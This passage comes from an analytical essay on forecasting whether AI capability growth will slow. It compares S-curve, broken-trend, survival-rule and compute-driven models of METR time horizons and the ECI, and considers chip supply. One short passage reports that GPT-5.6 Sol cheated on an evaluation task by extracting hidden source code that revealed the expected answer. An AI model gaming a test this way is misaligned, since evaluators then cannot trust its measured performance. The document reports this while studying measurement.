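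Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. On a logarithmic scale, a product of S-curves becomes a sum, and each component adds steady growth until its inflection point and very little afterwards. If the inflection points are evenly spaced, growth is exponential until the first, then slows in steps and stops after the last. Exponential growth therefore continues only if new components keep arriving. Forecasting a slowdown then means estimating the chance that no breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives in time, and Ge and colleagues leave that estimate to people who know the field.

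*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) takes a similar view of AI's longer history and fits a separate S-curve to each past wave of activity in academia and industry. The curves match the data well, but they describe waves that have already started and are little help in predicting when another will begin.

Ge and colleagues compared their curves with METR's by mean squared error.

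| Curve | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Time horizon | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | Results on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithm of time horizon | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | Results on individual tasks | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Results on individual tasks | 2,875 |

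The errors appear to be in squared minutes, which would make the typical error about 5 minutes for the single S-curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential. This difference doesn't settle which curve is right, because Ge and colleagues measured all the errors on the same AI models they used to fit the curves. In-sample errors like these favor curves with more parameters, and the S-curve has three while the exponential has two.

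The single S-curve is also the only one fitted to minimize the error in the table. The last row shows how much this matters. The product of exponentials is almost identical to METR's curve when its reasoning term is close to zero, so it should fit at least about as well under a common criterion, but its error is more than eight times as large.

Squared error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Predicting 200 seconds for GPT-2 instead of 2 seconds is a hundredfold mistake, but it adds only 11 to the sum of squared errors. A 10% mistake on a model with a two-hour time horizon adds 144. The S-curve can therefore have the best score if it fits the last few models closely, even if it fits the earlier ones badly. Measuring error on a logarithmic scale would avoid this.

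Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is in-sample and that the fits optimize different things. They say they aim to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. A later version for the machine learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats the modest aim and also calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts. They are right that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. Moss reached a similar conclusion with a fairer comparison that used the same statistical model and score for every curve.

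### The S-curve against later models

The single S-curve implies a ceiling that can be tested against later models. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. METR's original time-horizon estimates for models released on either side of that date were 110 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, so the ceiling should be around four hours.

METR has since changed its tasks, and scores on the two versions are not interchangeable. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven AI systems measured on both and found that one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). If we apply that rate starting from GPT-5's two scores, a four-hour ceiling on the old version becomes about seven hours on the new one.

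Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 four days before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, and METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both estimates are well above the seven-hour ceiling, but their confidence intervals start at 5 hours, so neither result rules out the ceiling on its own.

Someone could also read the two estimates as a plateau at a higher level, since time horizon didn't rise between February and June, though the GPT-5.6 Sol estimate depends heavily on how METR treats cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures. If it counted them as successes, the estimate would be more than 270 hours, at least 4.6 doublings higher.

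The ECI shows no flattening between the same two models. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, Claude Opus 4.6 has 155.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.1, a gain of 6 points in five months. That is about 14 points a year, the same as the trend for reasoning models. This is hard to reconcile with an inflection point in June 2025.

The model with separate base and reasoning components is harder to judge, because its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and flattens only after that. That trend was well below the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so the forecast was probably too low even before its plateau. The plateau could still happen, though. METR's November update found continued exponential growth on tasks a computer can check, but it came only a few months after the projected bend.

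A future bend in the time-horizon trend could also come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. The longest METR tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how quickly difficulty for AI rises beyond that length. If it rises steeply, time horizon will flatten even while AI keeps improving at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian suggest also tracking what they call Rasch ability, which they estimate mainly from which tasks an AI solves, without converting the result into human time. After rescaling, Rasch ability follows METR's published time horizons almost exactly, so the exponential growth so far does not depend on that conversion. If time horizon later bends and Rasch ability doesn't, the human-time scale is the likely cause.

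### Trends with a break

A broken trend is a line whose slope changes at some date τ:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, so the ratio (b + c)/b measures the change of pace. A value of 2 means that the pace doubled, and a value that stays below 0.5 for the whole forecast period is a significant slowdown at k = 0.5. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculated this ratio for Claude Mythos Preview, splitting the trend at a specific earlier model.

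In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark. One was a straight line, and another used separate lines for reasoning models and for all other models. A third was a line with at most one break, which an algorithm placed where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. The other five accelerated smoothly, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

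Epoch tested the curves with expanding windows. It fitted each curve to the earliest data and used it to predict all later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. Epoch had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead. It also checked whether the ranking changed when it removed single observations or short stretches of data.

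The ECI, time horizon and the math index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, the pair of separate lines did best, with reasoning models starting with a jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

A single straight line did best on the WeirdML index. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which give a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can use those checks for training. Epoch cautions that progress may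 not have sped up as much on other work.

These tests are more informative than in-sample errors, but they provide little evidence about a future slowdown. Six of the eight curves cannot bend downward, because Epoch was asking whether progress had accelerated. Nobody could have drawn the separate line for reasoning models before September 2024, so its success is partly due to hindsight. Errors over six months also poorly predict errors over three years.

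Even the date of the break is uncertain. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the break at April 2024 for the ECI but at October 2024 for time horizon, where it found a smaller speed-up of 40%.

The next break in the trend could take half a year or more to detect. In its September analysis, Epoch AI extended the trend line for reasoning models to January 1, 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166.2 to 176.4 for a new record-setting model. If the frontier had slowed to half its pace on the day Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it would be at about 166.5 by then, just inside the interval.

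That doesn't seem to have happened. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, an undated page with newer scores, lists a best ECI score of 173. The scale has shifted since September, changing Claude Opus 4.5's score by two points. Subtracting two points from 173 would still leave 171, above the line's value of 168.8 for early December.

### The age of a trend as evidence

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) is a reply to S-curve arguments. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to the assumption that it will do so just when someone analyzes it. He cites United Nations demographers, who kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters, who kept predicting that growth in solar installations would level off. Both trends continued. In his leading example, the next model released after Ge and colleagues'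 analysis exceeded their S-curve.

Alexander also describes a trend that did end. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. The failed predictions show that people can call a plateau too early, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because Alexander chose them for having failed.

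More usefully, Alexander challenges anyone who expects a plateau to model the causes of progress, including data center growth and better algorithms, and explain where existing models go wrong. Otherwise, Alexander argues, they should treat the trend as a black box and expect it to last about as long again as it already has.

A simple assumption turns this into a probability. Suppose that a trend will last D years in total, that it has already lasted T years, and that today is a random moment in its life. Then T/D is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend survives another t years if D is greater than T + t, which means that T/D is less than T/(T + t). The probability of that is

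P(survives another t years) = T / (T + t)

For a trend that has lasted 7 years, the chance of surviving another 3 is 7/10, so the chance that it ends within 3 years is 30%. The chance that it ends within 2 years is 22%, the figure Alexander gives. The median remaining life equals the trend's present age. (The mean is infinite, because very long lives remain too likely.)

The result depends heavily on when the trend began.

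| Start of the trend | Age | Ends within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Alexander's start of the scaling era | 7 years | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| March 2023, GPT-4 | 3.75 years | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| September 2024, reasoning models | 2.25 years | 31% | 47% | 57% |

Each start date marks the beginning of a different trend. AI has improved rapidly since at least 2019, but the present pace of 14 ECI points a year began only in September 2024. A forecaster who takes that pace as the baseline should use the last row.

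These probabilities cover any end to the trend, including a speed-up, which is how the trend among earlier models ended. A slowdown counts only if it cuts the gain over a three-year period by more than half, so it also has to start early enough. A complete stall has to begin in the first 18 months, and a drop to a quarter of the old pace has to begin in the first year. A drop to exactly half the old pace can't cut the gain by more than half, no matter when it begins.

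A 7-year-old trend has an 18% chance of ending within 18 months and a 13% chance of ending within a year. If half of all endings are speed-ups (an invented figure), the probability of a significant slowdown is 9% if the other endings are complete stalls and 6% if progress continues at a quarter of its old pace. For the trend that began with reasoning models, the same calculations give 20% and 15%.

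The rule assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about what causes the trend. AI forecasters do know something about the causes, such as how many data centers companies are building, and they should adjust the estimate to reflect it. The rule is most useful as a starting point and as a check on anyone who puts the chance of a break near zero.

### Averaging over curves

A forecaster who can't choose one curve can keep several and average their answers:

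P(slowdown) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

Each P is the probability of a slowdown under one curve, and the weights w add up to 1. The forecaster can set the weights by testing how well each curve predicts data withheld from its fit. A curve's log score, S, is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the observed outcomes. If the curves start with equal weights, each curve's new weight is proportional to e^S.

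For example, suppose a broken line has a log score of −9.2, an exponential −10.0 and an S-curve −11.5. Their weights are then 65%, 29% and 6%. If their slowdown probabilities are 9%, 3% and 95%, the weighted average is 13%. The S-curve accounts for almost half of that, although it has the lowest score.

The formula can give too little weight to the lower-scoring curves. It converts a gap of 6 points into odds of about 400 to 1, yet Moss considers four curves equally good even though their scores differ by up to about 6 points. METR's results are also not independent, so a forecaster should shrink the differences between scores before converting them into weights.

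Forecasters also can't use performance on past data to decide how much weight to give a plateau that is still several years away. An S-curve with an inflection point in 2030 makes nearly the same predictions for past data as an exponential, so it gets nearly the same score and keeps its initial weight. Past data can lower the weight only of plateaus that should already be visible, such as one at four hours. Forecasters have to weight later plateaus using other evidence, such as the survival rule or the outlook for compute and money.

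Leaving S-curves out of a forecast is a modeling choice that can strongly affect the estimated chance of a slowdown. Moss describes a forecaster who splits belief evenly between the quadratic and power-law curves. That forecaster would give a slowdown almost no chance, mainly because they gave the S-curve no weight.

Giving even a small weight to a plateau model has a large effect on the forecast. In the earlier invented example, time horizon grows by 2 doublings a year with yearly surprises of 0.6 doublings, and the random walk gives a 0.9% chance of gaining fewer than 3 doublings in three years. We now add a plateau model in which the three-year gain averages 1 doubling, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

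| Weight on the plateau model | Median gain, in doublings | 5th percentile | Probability of a significant slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 3.9 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 5.9 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 10% | 5.8 | 1.0 | 11% |
| 20% | 5.6 | 0.7 | 21% |

Giving the plateau model a 10% weight barely moves the median forecast but makes a significant slowdown about twelve times as likely, raising its probability to 11%. Nearly all of that 11% comes from the plateau model, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the forecaster's judgment about plateaus. The random walk contributes more when yearly surprises are larger. With surprises of 1.2 doublings, the probability of a significant slowdown is 12% under the random walk alone and 21% when the plateau model has a 10% weight.

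The plateau model matters even more over long periods. Over ten years, the random walk alone gives a 0.06% chance of a significant slowdown, while putting 10% weight on a plateau raises the chance to about 10%. That weight is probably too low for ten years, since the trend has more time to end. Under the survival rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 30% chance of ending within three years and a 59% chance of ending within ten.

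## Models that tie capability growth to computing power

A driver model estimates how capability depends on an input such as compute, then projects capability if that input grows more slowly. The survival rule, by contrast, uses only the age of a trend. Because companies plan their computing capacity years ahead, a forecaster can find evidence of slower compute growth and predict a slowdown before it appears in any capability score. Lead times also lengthen as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about half a year for buying chips and four to five years for building a new chip factory.

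The clearest example is a November 2025 paper by Whitfill and colleagues. They conclude that METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute has been quadrupling every year, halving its growth rate means it doubles every year.

### From compute to time horizon

The derivation starts with two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by the algorithmic multiplier A:

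Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The second equation, which comes from an economic model of research by Charles Jones, describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise it, and progress already made lowers it. If E grows steadily, these two effects come into balance when

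growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The first equation gives the growth of the time horizon. Write ε for the elasticity of time horizon to compute, meaning the percentage change in time horizon that goes with a 1% change in training compute when algorithms stay the same. Better algorithms act like extra compute, so

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the last two lines combine into

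growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

So far ε could change as AI improves. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out with two observations: from 2019 to 2025, time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If both growth rates in the last equation are constant, and λ/β is too, ε must also be constant. That makes F a power law, in which every doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If the power law continues to hold, the forecast needs only one ratio from the past:

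future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Their estimate of ε is 0.454, so with the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. For λ/β they cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI by Ho and Whitfill (2025). Together, these estimates imply that the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. This roughly matches OpenAI's record, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

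Algorithmic progress takes time to reach the balance in the second equation. After compute growth changes, the gap between algorithmic progress and its new steady pace halves every ln 2 / (λ × growth of E) years. With λ = 1, an invented value, the halving time is six months if experimental compute quadruples each year and one year if it only doubles. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate a lag of months and leave it out. That is reasonable for a forecast to 2033, but in a one-year forecast much of the algorithmic slowdown would come after the forecast period ended.

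The model implies that if companies kept all their current chips but added none, the growth rate of the time horizon would fall toward zero. Companies would still find better algorithms, but each improvement would take longer than the last.

### The test on two model families

Time horizon and compute rose over the same years, along with many other things, so the historical record can't isolate ε. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for models that differed in compute but shared algorithms. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families that each include several sizes trained in nearly the same way. If ε is constant, the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

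The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the constants did not account for. The points leveled off somewhat at the top, which would mean extra compute helps the largest models less.

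Part of the flattening may come from how Meta trained its models. For any amount of compute, there is a best balance between model size and the amount of training data. Meta trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the balance differs between them. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss (the model's error in predicting text). This raised the R² to 0.949, but some flattening remained.

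This test is more informative than the two historical trends because it holds algorithms fixed, but it is small. The same models appear on several benchmarks, so the 30 points amount to fewer than 30 independent observations. Whitfill and colleagues report that training compute spans about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) across the data, but Llama 3.1 covers less than two of them. Neither family consists of reasoning models, the type that has led AI progress since late 2024.

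Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress by dividing time-horizon growth by ε and subtracting compute growth. Their central estimate is 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, which reflects how loosely the data constrain ε.

### Delays under OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on a projection of OpenAI's research compute, which excludes the compute that serves users. They estimated this compute since 2018 from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028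 and then slows.

| Milestone | Reliability | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks | 50% | 2 years |
| One-month tasks | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks | 80% | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, with diminishing returns to compute | 50% | 7 years |

If progress slows to a fraction f of its old pace, a milestone originally expected D years after the slowdown begins will arrive D × (1/f − 1) years late. At a third of the old pace, a milestone expected one year after the slowdown begins will be two years late, and one expected three years after will be six years late.

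The published delays imply a slowdown of about that size. The 80% time horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% one, or about 2.3 doublings behind. On the old trend those doublings take 16 months. In the forecast they take three years longer than that, so progress runs at roughly 30% of its former pace. (The delays are in whole years, so anything from 25% to 40% is possible.)

Whether this scenario counts as a significant slowdown depends on the forecast period. Suppose progress falls to a third of its old pace at the start of 2028. Over the three years from that date, AI would make a third of the expected gain, well below the threshold at k = 0.5. A three-year period from the start of 2027 would include one year at full speed, so AI would make 56% of the expected gain, just above the threshold.

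Errors in today's measurements also matter more when progress is slow. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' time horizons by 28–47%, or about half a doubling. This brings every milestone forward by three or four months on the old trend, and by eight to twelve months at a third of that pace.

The paper estimates how late each milestone would be if OpenAI's compute followed this path and the model were right. It gives no probability for this path, for faster or slower ones, or for the model being right, so none of these figures is the probability of a slowdown. Reading "a four-year delay" as the paper's forecast treats one illustrative scenario as certain.

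Suppose the baseline is fourfold growth in compute a year, or 64-fold over three years. In the basic model, a significant slowdown then occurs if compute grows less than eightfold over those three years, so the probability of a slowdown is the probability that compute growth falls below that threshold.

### Staff, diminishing returns and the split of compute

Whitfill and colleagues tested how much the result depends on their assumptions. The basic model leaves out researchers. In an appendix, they replace experimental compute, E, with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of research staff and α is the weight on labor. Ho and Whitfill estimate that α is 0.67 for OpenAI, which gives labor about twice the weight of experimental compute. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If staff growth continues at that rate while compute growth halves, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead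 of the basic model's 50%.

The change is small because training compute still acts directly on capability and staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. It still matters at k = 0.5, because 55% of the old pace remains and the halving no longer counts as a significant slowdown. With a baseline of fourfold growth, compute growth would have to fall to about 1.8-fold a year, instead of twofold, for a significant slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues add that slower investment would probably slow hiring too. If staff growth fell in step with compute growth, the original result would return.

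The forecast changes more when the model allows for diminishing returns, which an appendix tests. The flattening in the two model families could mean that ε falls as compute grows. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allowed this, the R² rose to 0.972 and ε did decline. The delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven, because each further doubling of the time horizon takes more compute than the last, and compute grows more slowly. They describe their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish, and an upper bound if returns increase.

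Diminishing returns would also slow progress, even if compute growth stayed the same. For instance, if ε were proportional to C^(−0.1) (the exponent is invented), it would halve with every thousandfold increase in training compute, which takes about five years if compute grows fourfold a year. A forecaster who only watches for falling investment would miss this slowdown. The evidence for diminishing returns is weak, since a curve with an extra parameter almost always fits better, and the flattening comes from the same few models as the rest of the test.

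A further assumption is that the shares of compute used for training and experiments stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues show that this doesn't matter if the two shares are proportional to their returns, which they consider plausible. But that seems inconsistent with their own numbers. With λ/β at 0.95, the two shares would have to be about equal, whereas elsewhere in the paper they assume that training uses a tenth of the total.

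This gives companies some room to adapt. Suppose total compute grows eightfold over three years instead of 64-fold, and a company raises the share it uses for training from a tenth to half. Training compute then grows 40-fold and experimental compute 4.4-fold. Ignoring lags, the gain in time horizon is 63% of what was expected, compared with 50% if the shares had stayed the same. The company would avoid a significant slowdown over those three years, but it could not repeat the shift in the next three.

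### What two steady trends can show

Any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew exponentially, so the same reasoning could lead to the conclusion that growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in staff. The paper gets the causal link from compute to capability from its two starting equations and uses the historical trends only to set a number.

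The Llama and Qwen test supports the first equation, which links effective compute to time horizon. It does not test the second, which links experimental compute to better algorithms, because it holds algorithms fixed. Yet with λ/β at 0.95, the second equation accounts for almost half of compute's predicted effect.

The size of the predicted slowdown depends on how closely algorithmic progress is tied to compute for experiments. In an extreme case, algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year no matter how much of that compute companies have. Cutting training compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year then slows time-horizon growth by only 26%, about half as much as in the original model and far from a significant slowdown.

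Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the test as broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it can't separate their model from others in which ε is constant. They also say that nothing guarantees the relation will hold after 2025, but they expect it to because F has behaved like a power law over many orders of magnitude of compute.

The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes is a reason to doubt that ε is constant. The historical trend includes that stretch, so an estimate of ε based on the trend may be too high for longer tasks. Compute would then produce less progress than the model implies. This would affect both fast and slow compute paths, so it would change the dates of milestones more than the gap between the two paths.

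The trend has also become less steady. The paper treated a constant seven-month doubling time as a basic fact, but in METR's January 2026 revision the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before, and the doubling time since 2023 was only 131 days. If time horizon is proportional to compute, a 50% higher exponential growth rate in time horizon requires the same increase for compute, for example from fourfold a year to eightfold. Otherwise something else sped up progress, such as the move to reasoning models.

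### Compute or labor as the limit on research

The basic model also rules out by assumption a software-only singularity, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve AI methods without needing more compute. In the model, extra researchers, whether human or AI, contribute nothing to algorithms, so automating research cannot start the process. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the time before any such acceleration begins. How much weight the forecast deserves therefore depends on whether compute or labor limits research.

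Economists often describe two inputs with a "constant elasticity of substitution" formula. Applied to AI research, it is

R = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute, L is research labor, a sets their relative weight, and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements. Unlimited labor with fixed compute can then raise R only to a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, calculates that ceiling with equal weights on the two inputs.

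| ρ | Fastest possible progress with today's compute | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's pace | Near the low end of economic estimates |
| −0.4 | 6 times | Epoch AI's example from US manufacturing |
| −0.2 | 32 times | Low end of the range Forethought considers likely |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | Within that range |
| 0 | No limit | Long-run economic growth |

Economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but Forethought argues that they exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research. The estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could raise labor by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. They also tend to cover short periods. Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because firms learn to organize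 production around whichever input is plentiful.

The argument that bears most directly on Whitfill and colleagues' second equation is that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so the effective supply of experiments can grow while compute stays fixed. A skeptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and better algorithms don't reduce the compute those require. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

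Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate ρ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that compute and labor are substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that adjusts for the growing scale of the best AI models. The answer depends on whether researchers need experiments near frontier scale, which is disputed, and four companies over ten years provide too little data to settle it.

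Suppose AI does all the research, the amount of AI labor rises in proportion to A, and compute is fixed. The growth rate of algorithms is then proportional to A^(αλ − β), so progress accelerates only if αλ/β is greater than 1. With Ho and Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI, αλ/β is 0.64, so progress gradually slows. But if better algorithms also multiply the number of experiments in the same proportion, as Forethought argues, progress accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate this ratio at 0.95, so a small error could reverse the conclusion.

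Forethought assumes higher returns and considers a software-only singularity plausible. It puts the chance of one at 10–40%, meaning that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. It made this judgment in May 2025, when much less of AI research was automated.

More recent evidence suggests that labor matters more than the basic model allows. METR studied Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 and concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. According to Infobae, METR estimates that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for so long.

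If that is right, capability growth nearly doubled without the matching rise in compute growth that strict proportionality requires. But METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The published statement is also about training compute, so a shift of compute toward experiments could have contributed to the faster capability growth.

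The version of the model with labor can produce some acceleration of this kind. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, but the figure is useful as a high-end scenario. With the OpenAI estimates above, a one-time 12-fold increase in research labor would eventually make algorithms 4.9 times as good and add one extra doubling of the time horizon, equal to about seven months of progress at the old pace. Progress would then return to its earlier rate unless AI labor kept growing just as fast.

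Experiments on narrower tasks show similar but smaller effects. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measures human time saved on one task, so a company that spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish would gain less.

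When AI works alone, the results have been weaker. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each additional 1% speedup. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. People did better than every model once the budget exceeded $3,300.

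The contest also shows that algorithms can improve a great deal without more compute. Contestants made training 33 times as fast on standardized hardware, and a single run takes only minutes. This supports Forethought's claim that some lines of research need few chips, although methods that help a tiny model don't always help a large one.

The value of ρ affects the probability of a slowdown because it determines how much AI labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If ρ is close to zero, companies with fewer chips than planned could make up much of the loss by automating more research. If ρ is well below zero, automation makes labor plentiful but compute remains scarce, so Whitfill and colleagues' basic assumption becomes more accurate over time. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks for Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding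 of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Longer forecasts need to give some weight to both cases.

### The forecast for 2026

Whitfill and colleagues' model follows the old seven-month trend until compute slows, so its path for 2026 is easy to reconstruct. The table starts that path from GPT-5, released in August 2025, which METR estimated at 214 minutes in its January 2026 revision. The table then compares the path with METR's estimates for later models. Lee reports the first two of these estimates.

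| Model | Released | Seven-month trend from GPT-5 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 6.5 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 10 hours | 11.3 hours |

The forecast was made for OpenAI, and the two OpenAI models are close to its projected path. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is nearly double the projected 6.5 hours, though that projection is still within METR's wide confidence interval. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be far higher if METR counted the model's attempts at cheating as successes. Overall, the 2026 results provide some evidence that the forecast was too cautious about the years before the slowdown, and none that it was too optimistic.

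AI capabilities may have grown more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's measure predicted. The delays in the paper apply to benchmark tasks, so a forecaster interested in work inside companies would need to estimate separately how AI performance on that work responds to compute.

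A close match in 2026 is weak evidence for the link to compute, because a straight line through past time horizons gives the same numbers for that year without using compute. The two forecasts differ only once compute growth changes, which happens around 2028 in OpenAI's 2025 projection. Until then, the best available tests come from companies whose compute growth differs from the trend, and Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against strict proportionality.

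## Whether compute, money and data will keep growing

OpenAI's projection covers one company. The chance of a slowdown across the field depends on how long all the leading developers can keep adding chips, and on whether they can also get enough power, money, data and researchers.

In 2024 Epoch AI studied how far training could scale by 2030, using chipmakers' expansion plans and forecasts of electricity supply. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Whether companies would attempt such a run depended on their willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

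Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, was also optimistic. If the trends it identified continued, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025 and need training clusters costing about $200 billion. The report looked at compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and found no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030.

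Calling growth "feasible" does not give its probability, though, and growth needs all five inputs at once. If each input had a 90% chance of keeping pace (an invented figure) and the five were independent, there would be a 59% chance that all of them kept pace.

### Chips

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that annual growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024. The data also show a possible further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

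Capability sped up over the same period, so slower growth in worldwide chip sales does not automatically mean slower AI progress.

Because chips stay in use for years, the world's total computing power would keep growing for a while even if sales stopped growing. When the computing power added each year is 2.5 times what was added the year before, the past year's chips make up 60% of the total. The table gives illustrative calculations of how much the total would grow in three years under different assumptions, ignoring chips that go out of service.

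| Computing power added each year | Total after three years | Share of expected doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 15.6 times today's | 100% |
| Grows 1.56-fold a year | 5.7 times | 63% |
| Grows 1.4-fold a year (flat spending on better chips) | 4.7 times | 56% |
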